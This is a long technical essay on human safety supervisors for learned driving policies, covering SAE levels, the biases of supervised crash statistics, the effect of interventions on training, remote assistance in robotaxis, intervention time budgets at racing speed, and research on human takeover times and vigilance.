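Strictly, only Level 5 is "full driving automation". Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion article, quotes a passage of the standard under which calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated" is "incorrect and should be avoided". By that test the criticism is true, but it would also be true of a car that raced round one circuit all day with nobody watching, because that car could not drive anywhere else. The boundary that matters for the criticism is between Levels 3 and 4, where people stop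 being responsible for the system's failures.

The guard of a learned policy supervises the system and intervenes as necessary, which are the driver's duties at Levels 1 and 2 of the SAE scale. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chairs the committee behind the standard, rejects the idea of a system that does the whole driving task "except sometimes it screws up". If the person has to keep paying attention, she says, it is not an automated driving system. She adds that even a Level 3 car cannot sensibly hand over control in an emergency and has to get through it by itself before doing so. The guard of a learned policy, by contrast, must act during the emergency.

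But the levels describe what the designers intend, and a policy in training is unfinished. SAE International assigns roles according to the system's design and notes that nobody can tell a system's level by observation alone. A driver who stops watching a Level 1 system still counts as its driver. By the same reasoning, having a safety driver does not determine a prototype's level, which depends on whether the finished system is meant to need one. The standard also covers only roads open to the public, so it applies to a race track by analogy at best. Wendling herself calls the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is".

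### What a supervised test measures

Suppose a policy makes one error per 100 km that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and the human supervisor misses 1% of these errors. The supervised car then crashes once per 10,000 km. This rate is accurate for the policy and supervisor together, but the policy alone would crash once per 100 km.

More generally, let $\lambda$ be the rate of crash-bound errors and $m$ the share that the supervisor misses. Then

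$$\text{crash rate with the supervisor} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{crash rate without} = \lambda$$

and the supervisor's departure multiplies the crash rate by $1/m$. The better the supervisor, the bigger the jump. Nor is $m$ a constant that one could measure once and divide out, because it depends on the speed of the car and on how tired the supervisor is.

Anyone who also counted takeovers would get a warning, since the supervisor in the example takes over 99 times in those 10,000 km. But some takeovers are unnecessary, and the count does not show how many. Here are two imaginary policies, each tested over 10,000 km:

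| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-bound errors | 100 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 1% | 10% |
| Necessary takeovers | 99 | 9 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 0 | 90 |
| Takeovers in the log | 99 | 99 |
| Crashes in the log | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes if driving alone | 100 | 10 |

The two policies produce identical logs, though policy A is ten times as dangerous without a supervisor. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to review each takeover and judge what the policy would have done next, perhaps by using a simulator. The accuracy of a simulated result would then be limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

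There is a cruder way out, which is to count every takeover as a failure and add the crashes. If $f$ is the rate of unnecessary takeovers, the total is

$$\lambda(1-m) + f + \lambda m = \lambda + f$$

The total does not depend on the miss rate and is never lower than $\lambda$ on average, so it gives a pessimistic estimate of how the policy would do alone. Kendall and colleagues reported a measure of this kind, metres per disengagement, for their Twizy. A nervous supervisor makes a good policy look bad under this rule, but underestimating a policy is safer than overestimating it. A subtler problem is that the driver puts the car back in the middle of the lane at each takeover, so the test never shows what the policy would have done from the awkward position it had driven into.

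The length of a test matters as much as how errors are counted. Kendall's better policy drove its 250-metre route without a takeover. If errors fall at random along the road, an error-free run over a distance $D$ shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about $3/D$, because a policy with exactly that rate would complete the run without an error about one time in twenty ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). For 250 metres, this means less than one error per 83 metres. Showing with the same confidence that a policy crashes less than once per 10,000 km on its own would take 30,000 km of unsupervised driving without a crash. A supervised test can provide the same evidence if it covers 30,000 km without a crash or a takeover.

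### Errors without consequences

A good intervention prevents the crash, but it also keeps the policy from learning how serious the crash would have been. In Kendall's scheme, a takeover carried no penalty of its own, so a car drifting gently over the lane marking and a car heading for a wall both lost only the reward for driving on. That reward gives the policy no basis for preferring the harmless error to the disastrous one. HG-DAgger fills part of the gap with the human's recoveries, but these show how to get out of trouble, not how bad the outcome would have been.

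The supervisor's takeovers also provide less information as they become rarer, a weakness that Kendall and colleagues acknowledged. Their pixel-based policy trained for 35 episodes in under 300 metres of driving. At one error per 100 km, the rate in the example above, 35 takeovers would take 3,500 km, or 350 hours at the Twizy's speed limit. The policy would still receive the reward for speed, but would learn little from it about rare dangers.

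Another worry is that the policy comes to depend on the supervisor's help. The clearest experiment on this uses robot arms. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which replaces the human supervisor during training with simple rules. A person demonstrates the task once. As the policy practises, software compares the position of the arm's gripper or hand with a stretch of the demonstration that slides forward in time. If the nearest point in that stretch is more than 2 cm away and lies ahead, the software moves the arm to it. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the software returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops intervening permanently.

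Liu and colleagues left out this last rule on a task in which the arm hooks a drawer and pulls it open. The success rate peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell, and performance was better overall with the rule in place. They suggest that the policy may have come to rely on the corrections, or that the software may have misclassified small movements as being stuck and interrupted too often. Only the first explanation involves dependence, and the experiment does not separate the two. A human supervisor would be less likely to misjudge small movements in this way, and would normally step in less as the driving improved. The result is therefore a good reason to phase interventions out, but only weak evidence that they do lasting harm.

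The Twizy's driver put the car back where it started after every takeover, and related evidence suggests that such resets can limit what a policy learns. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formalises the problem of robots learning with few or no resets and compares training methods on six simulated tasks. In one, a gripper had to carry a mug to a marked place on a table. When the trained policies were started from random positions instead of the usual ones, two that had trained with very few resets lost 2% and 14.3% of their performance, while one that had trained with frequent resets lost 37.4%. The policy with frequent resets had spent its training close to the starting and finishing positions and had learned little about the rest of the table. A driving policy that always restarts from the centre of the lane could likewise learn little about driving from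 other positions.

The same experiments also show how much frequent resets help. On a task that required fitting a peg into a hole, the policy trained with frequent resets reached the maximum score of 1.00, and none of the others scored above 0.02. It also did best by a wide margin on two harder tasks, one in a simulated kitchen and one with a robotic hand and a light bulb. Where training without this help produced a working policy, that policy was more robust.

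Software supervisors have the same problems. Any supervisor that stops a bad action before it takes effect keeps the policy from observing the result, and this includes the software that Evans and colleagues propose to replace the human. They reject formal verification of the network because it can detect an unsafe policy but cannot correct it, and a policy at the start of training needs correction. It would therefore be odd to object to correction only when a human provides it.

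### One person for every car

Liu and colleagues call the remaining problem a "human bottleneck" because someone has to stay alert for as long as the robot trains. They argue that fatigue, slow or uneven reactions and wages limit how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way. They did not measure these effects, but they did test whether their software could do the job as fast as a person. They compared it with HIL-SERL, in which a human operator watches the arm and steers it out of trouble, and recorded how long each method took to produce a policy that succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials.

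| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The software was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, and it started from one demonstration instead of 20. A person still had to give the demonstration, pick the two recovery points on it, and label the successes that served as rewards. The method also depends on features of the task that racing lacks. The arm moves about a centimetre or less at each step towards a single object, and when it gets stuck, it stays put until the software moves it. A car that strays too far from the demonstrated line at speed may be unable to return to it.

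Sharma and colleagues give the cost of human help a number. In their model of a robot that gets occasional resets, action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$ with probability

$$\epsilon\,\rho(s') + (1-\epsilon)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $p$ describes where action $a$ normally leads from situation $s$, and $\rho$ describes the starting positions. At each step there is a chance $\epsilon$ that someone intervenes and puts the robot back at the start, so the robot runs for $1/\epsilon$ steps on average between interventions. Full autonomy means $\epsilon = 0$. Ordinary reinforcement learning experiments reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which on a real robot means every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues think it is reasonable for a person to intervene every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Kendall's Twizy needed intervention far more often. It covered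 8.5 metres per episode at no more than 10 km/h, so it drove for about three seconds or slightly longer between takeovers.

Standard algorithms do not work well when the supervisor just intervenes less often. Sharma and colleagues trained two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a swimming fish, and lengthened the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Both learned much worse. The cheetah's problem was its value estimates, each of which depends on the next in a chain that grew longer with the interval. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed this. The fish did not recover, because it had to reach a target and, without a reset, had to move away from it before it could practise again. A race car on a circuit is more like the cheetah because every lap returns it to the start, but unlike the cheetah it can hit a wall and need someone to pull it out.

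For a car, though, $\epsilon$ is the wrong measure of a supervisor's work, because it counts how often they act, and the work is mostly watching. A robot arm that has pushed its object out of reach can wait an hour for help, and Sharma's framework lets the robot ask for it. A car about to leave the track cannot wait, so its supervisor must watch all the time, even if they act only once a month, and ten cars need ten supervisors.

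One person can serve many more cars when requests for help can wait. Suppose a car stops and asks for help once in ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. That car would take up 0.5% of a person's time, so the same person could serve a hundred cars and still be idle half the time, though cars would occasionally have to queue. Supervision is expensive because the supervisor must be ready to respond within seconds, and reducing the number of errors doesn't change that requirement.

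Supervision is a modest burden in research on a single race car. Kendall's longer training session took 37 minutes. The burden becomes serious when training lasts for weeks, or when every car sold still needs a supervisor after training.

### Removing the supervisor after training

A policy that needs a supervisor only during training can still be fully autonomous afterwards, provided that it then passes a test without supervision. The supervisor is not part of the finished system, just as a driving instructor is not part of how a licensed driver drives.

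Sharma and colleagues have a formal version of this distinction. In what they call the deployment setting, the only thing that counts is how well the policy does when it starts afresh in the test environment:

$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The expectation covers the policy's own actions from an ordinary starting position, with nobody stepping in. In the continuing setting there is no separate test. The robot learns on the job, and its score is the average reward over its whole working life:

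$$\mathbb{C}(\mathbb{A}) = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The reply works for the deployment setting but not for a car that keeps learning in service under supervision, because the supervisor can never leave. Racing policies mostly belong to the deployment setting, since a team can train a policy before the race and freeze it for the race itself.

Liu and colleagues followed this procedure with their robot arms, switching off every intervention for the evaluation, and the policies succeeded in all 50 trials on each of the six tasks. By the rule used above for distances, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, which is fine for hanging up spoons but would be alarming as a chance of crashing on each lap. The demonstration of the power plug task took 99 steps and a policy trained from it needed 54, so at least in that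 case, help during training did not limit the policy to the helper's speed.

How much of the criticism still applies depends on whether the supervisor stays after training. If the supervisor leaves, the definitional claim is false of the finished car. The claim about evaluation also fails, as long as someone runs a solo test and reports that result instead of the supervised one. The claim about labour still holds for development, but the labour ends when training does. The claim about training holds up best, because the effects of the interventions remain in the network after the supervisor leaves. But that claim is then about how well the car drives, which a solo test can check, and not about whether it is autonomous.

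If the supervisor stays permanently, the definitional claim still holds, and the claim about labour holds for the life of the car. The claim about evaluation no longer applies, because the car and supervisor will be on the road together and their combined crash rate is the right figure to report. That figure is misleading only when someone uses it to predict how the car will do alone.

The reply is weak because a solo test requires the policy to drive without a supervisor before anyone knows that it can. On a closed track with nobody in or near the car, a failed test wrecks the car, or may only break a bumper if the car is a miniature. On a public road, a failed test could kill someone, so developers have to use evidence from supervised driving to argue that the supervisor can be removed. The pessimistic count of takeovers is useful for that argument, but it becomes expensive because the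 last few errors take so many kilometres to find.

### Takeover and advice in robotaxi services

Robotaxi services can still rely on people after removing the supervisor from the car. When a driverless Level 4 car meets a situation it cannot interpret, it can ask a remote assistant for information or advice and then proceed on its own, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

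In her SAE International interview, Wendling illustrates the difference between remote assistance and remote driving with a driverless car that comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals a person in the operations centre. If that person steers it past using a joystick and the car's cameras, they are driving remotely, and the car counts as Level 3. If they send an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre, they are assisting, and the car counts as Level 4. The two might look the same to a passenger. Wendling calls this distinction one of the most difficult questions in the 2021 revision, and an important one for companies that run driverless vehicles within a limited area of a city.

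European rule-makers have drawn a similar line. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance to exclude the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles provides for a "remote intervention operator", who may do some of an onboard operator's tasks but "shall not drive" the vehicle, as quoted in *Remote intervention* (2024), a French government document from DGITM. In the regulation, "intervention" means helping a car that keeps driving itself, which is almost the opposite of what the word means to a safety driver. A United Nations working group on automated driving could not agree on separate definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to define both as support for the car's tactical decisions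 while the system continues to perform the entire driving task.

A Level 4 car with remote assistance still depends on people, but differently from cars at the first three levels. If nobody answers its call, it must still bring itself to a safe stop. Its passengers may be late, and the car may block a lane, but the assistant is there to keep the trip going and does not have to notice and correct an error in time. Whether such a service is "fully autonomous" is mostly a question of definition. Under the strict wording of J3016 it is not, because it works only in certain places and conditions.

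The distinction matters when comparing safety records. A robotaxi with a monitor on board who watches the road and can stop the car is like the pair in the worked example, so its crash rate is $\lambda m$. A robotaxi with only remote assistants has nobody to catch a sudden error, so its crash rate is close to $\lambda$, apart from crashes that follow from bad advice. If both services had the same crash rate, it would be much better evidence for the software in the service without monitors on board.

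The industry does not expect to drop remote assistance soon. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium issued *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (SAE International, 2026), which gives guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants. One of its stated aims is to increase public trust in the vehicles.

Very little of this carries over to a race car with a remote operator at the trackside. Even if the operator has only a stop button, pressing it is an immediate safety-critical intervention, which BSI excludes from remote assistance. A race car could request advice on tactics, such as whether to attempt a pass on the next straight, but it could not stop in the middle of a corner to wait for advice about its speed.

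## How speed shortens the time left to intervene

Whether a person can save a fast car depends on how quickly they react and how quickly the car runs out of room. Mostly, geometry and tyre grip determine the time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of an error and the last moment when intervening can prevent a crash.

### The time budget on a straight

Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ on a straight track, with its nose at an angle $\theta$ to the track and its nearest front tyre a distance $w$ from the edge. The car moves sideways at $v\sin\theta$, so the tyre reaches the edge after $w/(v\sin\theta)$. Mammar, Glaser and Netto (2006), in *Time to Line Crossing for Lane Departure Avoidance*, give this as the usual formula for the time a driver has before the car crosses a lane boundary.

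A supervisor has less time than that, because the car needs room to turn back. If the tyres can provide a sideways acceleration $a$, the tightest circle the car can follow has radius $R = v^2/a$. While it turns through the angle $\theta$ to run parallel to the edge again, it moves a further $R(1-\cos\theta)$ sideways. The turn has to begin while that much room is left, so the time budget is

$$t = \frac{w - R(1-\cos\theta)}{v\sin\theta}, \qquad R = \frac{v^2}{a}$$

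The cases below are illustrative and use round numbers. The race car needs downforce (air pressing it onto the track) to reach 20 m/s², which is about twice the acceleration of gravity.

| Illustrative case | Sideways room needed to turn back from 5° | Budget at 5° | Budget at 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small road car: 10 km/h, $w$ = 1 m, $a$ = 8 m/s² | under 1 cm | 4.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Scale car: 8 m/s, $w$ = 1 m, $a$ = 5 m/s² | 5 cm | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
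| Full-size race car: 250 km/h, $w$ = 4 m, $a$ = 20 m/s² | 92 cm | 0.5 s | 0.03 s |

For the small road car, the formula assumes a turning radius of less than a metre, which no steering system allows. Using a more realistic radius of five metres shortens the time budget at 5° by less than a tenth of a second.

Doubling the heading error halves the time left to intervene in the road car and nearly eliminates it in the race car. For small angles, the distance needed to turn back is roughly $(v\sin\theta)^2/2a$, so it quadruples when the angle doubles. The race car then needs 3.7 of its 4 metres to turn back. Beyond about 10.5° it needs more than 4 metres, and steering alone cannot keep it on the track.

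The race car has half a second at 5° only because its track is wide and its grip is high. With the road car's 1 metre of room and 8 m/s² of grip, it would need 2.3 metres to turn back and would have no budget. The half second also assumes that the supervisor uses all the available grip. Using half of it doubles the radius of the turn and reduces the budget to 0.36 seconds.

### Why braking may not help

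If the supervisor brakes in a straight line instead, the car covers

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops, where $t$ is now the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. With a delay of one second and the accelerations from the table, the road car stops in 3.3 metres, the scale car in 14.4 and the race car in 190. The race car travels 69 of those metres before it begins to slow. *Robust Modeling and Controls for Racing on the Edge* (2022), which describes a full-size autonomous race car driven at 137 mph in Las Vegas, puts the distance covered while a human driver reacts at "several meters". That is generous to the driver, since a car at 137 mph covers six metres in a tenth of a second.

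In a corner, the supervisor may not be able to brake hard at all. A tyre has a limited amount of grip to divide between slowing the car and turning it. *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the standard model of this limit, the friction circle:

$$F_x^2 + F_y^2 \le (\mu F_z)^2$$

Here $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ the cornering force, $F_z$ the load on the tyres and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction. A car that uses 80% of its grip to turn has 60% left for braking, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If it uses all of its grip to turn, any braking makes the tyres slide.

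What happens next depends on which tyres slide, and braking tends to make the rear ones slide because it moves load from the rear axle to the front. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and a centre of gravity half a metre above the ground, braking at 1 g moves a fifth of the car's weight forward. A rear axle that carried half the weight then carries 30%, and it can hold the back of the car in the corner with correspondingly less force. HP Academy, a driver-training company, lists turning in while still braking as one way drivers make the rear tyres slide. According to Contact Patch's *Oversteer and understeer*, any car will spin if its rear wheels lock while the front ones keep rolling.

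Racing drivers deliberately brake into corners. The professionals interviewed for *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024) considered it most efficient to keep braking up to the apex, the innermost point of the line through the corner, and they use shifts of load to help the car rotate. They know how much grip they are already using, but a supervisor who takes over mid-corner has to guess. A remote operator with only a stop button cannot adjust the braking to suit the corner, so any adjustment has to come from the software that the button triggers.

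### When the crash is already certain

Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for an unrecoverable state, one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows. The term and definition come from the paper *Inevitable collision states*. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, where neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision.

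LaValle also shows that there are more of these states at higher speeds. For a robot moving along a line towards an obstacle, they begin at the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. At very low speed, a collision becomes unavoidable only when the robot is practically touching the obstacle. A safety driver at 10 km/h can therefore wait until the danger is obvious, because the car needs only half a metre to stop once the brakes act.

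At racing speed, the last recoverable state can pass before anything looks wrong. Suppose the race car from the table approaches a corner at 250 km/h, and its tyres can manage the corner at no more than 100 km/h. Slowing to that speed takes 101 metres. If the policy has not started braking 101 metres before the corner, the car will run wide, even though it is still in the middle of the track and pointing straight ahead. If a supervisor brakes half a second after that point, the car enters the corner at 167 km/h, where staying on the intended line would take 2.8 times the available grip. Because a fast policy normally brakes close to the last possible point, a supervisor cannot see that it has failed to brake until it is almost too late to act.

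A supervisor who intervenes earlier will also interrupt good driving. Suppose the supervisor needs one second, again a round figure, between seeing an error and turning the wheels. With the margins in the table, the supervisor can still save the road car from a heading error of more than 15°, the scale car from one of up to about 6.6° and the race car from one of up to about 3°. But a race car lining up for a corner by moving eight metres across the track over 150 metres of straight also points about 3° away from the track's direction. From a single glance, the supervisor cannot tell this change of line from the start of a crash. Intervening would protect the car, but under a scheme like Kendall's it would also teach the policy that a correct approach to the corner has little value.

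Ordinary driving habits are a poor guide to when to intervene at racing speed. *The limits of path error-neglecting in straight lane driving* describes an experiment in which drivers had to let the car drift and correct it only at the last moment they comfortably could. They started to correct at a roughly constant time from the line over a broad range of speeds. For the race car at 5°, the whole drift from its starting position to the edge takes 0.66 seconds, so a supervisor used to correcting at one second would already be late when the drift began.

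The boundary beyond which the car cannot be saved is also hard to mark on a screen for the supervisor. LaValle writes that, except in simple cases, there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is past saving. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety properly. Some automatic supervisors compute a usable boundary for a known track and a simplified car, but a person at the trackside has to judge it by eye.

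### Smaller cars, same human

Researchers often convert a miniature race car's speed to that of an equivalent full-size car. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, drove a 1/5-scale car at up to about 8 m/s and equated this with 144 km/h. *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020) equates 3 m/s in a 1:43 car with 465 km/h. Both papers multiply the miniature car's speed by the scale factor.

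The scaled speed of 465 km/h gives a fair idea of how fast the car looks. On a track also built to 1:43 scale, the car drifts to the edge in the same time as a full-size car would at that speed. But the scaled speed exaggerates the difficulty for the tyres, because rubber has as much friction on a small car as on a large one, so the small car can turn and brake in far less room relative to its size.

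Comparing the cars at the same level of grip means keeping $a$ fixed in the formula and dividing every length by $n$. The radius $v^2/a$ then shrinks by a factor of $n$, so the speed and the time budget each shrink by a factor of only $\sqrt{n}$. By this rule, the 1:43 car at 3 m/s uses as much grip as a full-size car at about 71 km/h. The scale car in the table, if built to 1/10 scale, corresponds to a full-size car at 91 km/h with 10 metres to spare. The supervisor of the full-size car has 4.3 seconds to correct a 5° error, while the supervisor of the miniature has 1.4 seconds and reacts no faster.

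Model aircraft present the same difficulty. *Isochronic system for testing of aircraft*, a patent for a method of testing pilots' reactions, starts from the observation that the pilot of a scale model has to react faster than the pilot of the real aircraft.

Researchers can avoid the problem by making the small car slower than it could be. Verma, Del Vecchio and Fathy (2008), in *Longitudinal Vehicle Dynamics Scaling and Implementation on a HIL Setup*, programmed a 1/13-scale car to imitate a military truck's engine and gearbox so that it would accelerate on the same timetable as the truck, with the truck's speed always 12.84 times the car's. Brennan and Alleyne (1999), in *A Scaled Testbed for Vehicle Control*, matched a scale car's steering response to that of an average full-size car by adjusting its speed and adding weights. Such cars are useful for rehearsing road traffic with realistic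 timing. In a race, though, the aim is to use all the available grip, which leaves less time to intervene.

A miniature car is therefore a demanding test of a supervisor's timing but an easier test in other respects. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, notes that small cars have lower top speeds and acceleration than real race cars and behave differently because of their chassis stiffness. Success with a miniature does not show that the same person could save a full-size car at 250 km/h, where the time to intervene given in the table is even shorter.

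### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a car that travels in the direction it points, at constant speed, on a straight track with constant grip. The car turns as tightly as possible the instant someone moves the wheel. Real cars fall short of this, mostly in ways that leave less time to intervene.

Steering takes time to act, because the wheels have to turn and the car's body has to begin rotating before the tyres develop their full cornering force. A remote link adds more delay. *Evolving controllers for simulated car racing* reports that a system for controlling 1/24-scale cars often lagged by more than 100 milliseconds, long enough for a 17-centimetre car to travel 30 centimetres. Each delay shortens the time the supervisor has to intervene. Grip also varies with the temperature of the track and tyres and with scraps of rubber on the surface, so nobody knows $a$ exactly.

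The policy may also keep steering towards the edge while the supervisor reacts, which increases the heading error. Once the tyres slide, the car's heading no longer shows where it is going. Mammar and colleagues concluded from their road tests that the time to line crossing is useful for detecting lane departures only if the calculation includes the vehicle's dynamics. *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing* likewise found that dividing sideways distance by sideways speed gave poor results for ordinary driving, while a method that allowed for the car's curved path fitted well. The simple formula can overestimate the time left, but it can also underestimate it when the car is already curving back towards the middle.

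Corners make the biggest difference. By Mammar and colleagues' approximation, a car that goes straight on where the track bends reaches the outer edge after about $\sqrt{2w/a_c}$, where $a_c$ is the sideways acceleration that the bend requires. For the race car, this is 0.63 seconds in a bend that takes all of its 20 m/s². But the supervisor has to act much sooner. If the car starts to turn $t$ seconds late, even the tightest possible turn begins $vt$ metres too far along, and the car leaves a corner of angle $\varphi$ too wide by $vt\sin\varphi$. In a 30° corner with 4 metres to spare at the exit, the supervisor therefore has about 0.12 seconds. Slowing down would allow more time, but a car at the limit of grip cannot brake without sliding.

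## How well people notice errors and take over

A supervisor has about half a second to act when a race car drifts off a straight at 5°, and about 1.4 seconds when a scale car does. In studies of people taking over from automated cars, mostly on simulated public roads, average takeover times range from under a second to nearly 20 seconds. Alarms, practice and urgency all affect these times, so no single figure can settle whether people react too slowly to supervise a car at racing speed.

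### The parts of the delay

To correct an error, the supervisor has to notice that something has changed, judge whether it is dangerous, decide what to do and move. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the process similarly but adds a stage for returning the hands and feet to the controls. It measures takeover time from the alarm, or from the event on the road if there is no alarm, until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

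Movement can be the slowest part of taking over. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and understand the alarm. A safety driver can avoid most of that delay by keeping both hands around the wheel, but still has to notice and judge the error. Because an alarm largely removes the need to notice the error, times measured with one are weak evidence of how quickly people find errors unaided.

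### Takeovers after an alarm

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, and most of the experiments used an alarm. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds overall and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest coming from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. People tend to take longer when they have more time. An earlier review found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when the warning came 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds ahead. The overall average therefore reflects how soon people felt they had to act as well as how fast they could act.

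In comparisons within the same experiment, participants took control a full second sooner the second time than the first, and about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request. Using a hand-held device delayed them by 1.33 seconds. They responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few experiments tested this.

Within experiments, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with an alarm than without one. Across experiments, however, the average response time was shorter without an alarm (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), probably because experiments without alarms more often studied Level 2 automation, where the driver is supposed to watch the road. A driver who is already watching may respond as quickly without an alarm as a distracted driver does with one.

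Zhang and colleagues point out that the average times also leave out people who never reacted, and that crashes depend on the slowest responses. But they also excluded experiments in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel, which makes the average too pessimistic for an attentive safety driver.

Professional test drivers do much better. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports that companies testing in California filed for September 2014 to November 2015. After an alert about a system failure, Google's drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84. These times are measured from the alert, so they exclude the time drivers would have needed to notice the failure themselves. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average, so some takeovers must have been much slower. Reaction times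 also grew as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to growing trust. Nearly all of the takeovers happened on urban streets, with only 13 of 652 on highways.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. Even Google's drivers would usually have responded too late to keep the car in its lane.

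### Errors that the supervisor has to find

A person supervising a learned policy normally gets no alarm when it makes an error. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty people sat in a stationary simulator and watched an automated car drive round bends on a 3-metre-wide road at 8 m/s. Several seconds into each 15-second trial, the software began to turn the car slightly too much or too little, with no warning. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. In half the trials, they also had to count particular letters in a stream of spoken letters.

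The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. Call this time $T$. Without the listening task, the time still left when people took over was on average

$$0.33 + 0.36\,T \ \text{seconds}$$

so they had used up $0.64\,T - 0.33$ seconds. They responded faster to severe failures than to mild ones, but with less time to spare. The table sets the results beside those for takeovers after an alarm. The last three times come from applying the formula to the failures that participants saw repeatedly.

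| Situation | Warning | Average time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Trained test drivers, public roads (Dixit and colleagues) | Alert from the car | 0.83 s |
| All 129 experiments (Zhang and colleagues) | Usually an alarm | 2.72 s |
| Urgent situations in those experiments | Usually an alarm | 2.25 s |
| Steering failure, 2.2 s from the road edge (Mole and colleagues) | None | 1.1 s |
| Steering failure, 4.7 s from the road edge | None | 2.7 s |
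| Steering failure, 9.6 s from the road edge | None | 5.8 s |

After pulling the paddle to take over, participants still had to correct the steering, and their first turn of the wheel peaked 0.64 seconds later on average. In the most urgent case, the full correction therefore came about 1.7 seconds after the failure began.

The formula cannot be extrapolated to racing, because at $T = 0.5$ it gives a response time of zero, which is impossible. Somewhere below the 2.2 seconds tested, response times must stop shrinking and the margin must fall to zero. The experiment does not show where this happens, and half a second is far below what it tested.

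Within the tested range, participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials, always after taking over. Mole and colleagues then used their data to predict how new drivers would perform, counting a takeover as too late if it came less than half a second before the car would reach the road edge. For a failure that would take the car to the edge in 2 seconds, they predicted that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late, or 4.4% with the listening task. They consider these figures a best case because their participants met a failure in every trial and had no traffic to watch. To allow for surprise, they added one second to the takeover times, the difference that Zhang and colleagues had found between first and second takeovers. With this delay, they predicted that more than 75% of failures would end outside the lane on two typical bends, a rural one at 60 mph and a motorway one at 70 mph.

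Choosing quick supervisors would remove only part of this risk, because someone who usually reacts in a second will sometimes take much longer. About 61% of the spread in the predicted margins came from differences between trials by the same person, and 35% from differences between people.

### Watching for rare errors

Participants in these experiments knew that they would soon have to act. Supervising a policy that rarely fails is a different job, and psychologists were studying similar ones long before automated cars existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms, argues that automation can expand the human operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers give the machine the tasks it can do and leave the operator to watch it and deal with its failures, which people do badly.

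Bainbridge took part of her evidence from Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators in the 1940s. According to the passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities. Psychologists call this decline in attention a vigilance decrement. Most of it comes in the first 15 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, and performance then levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

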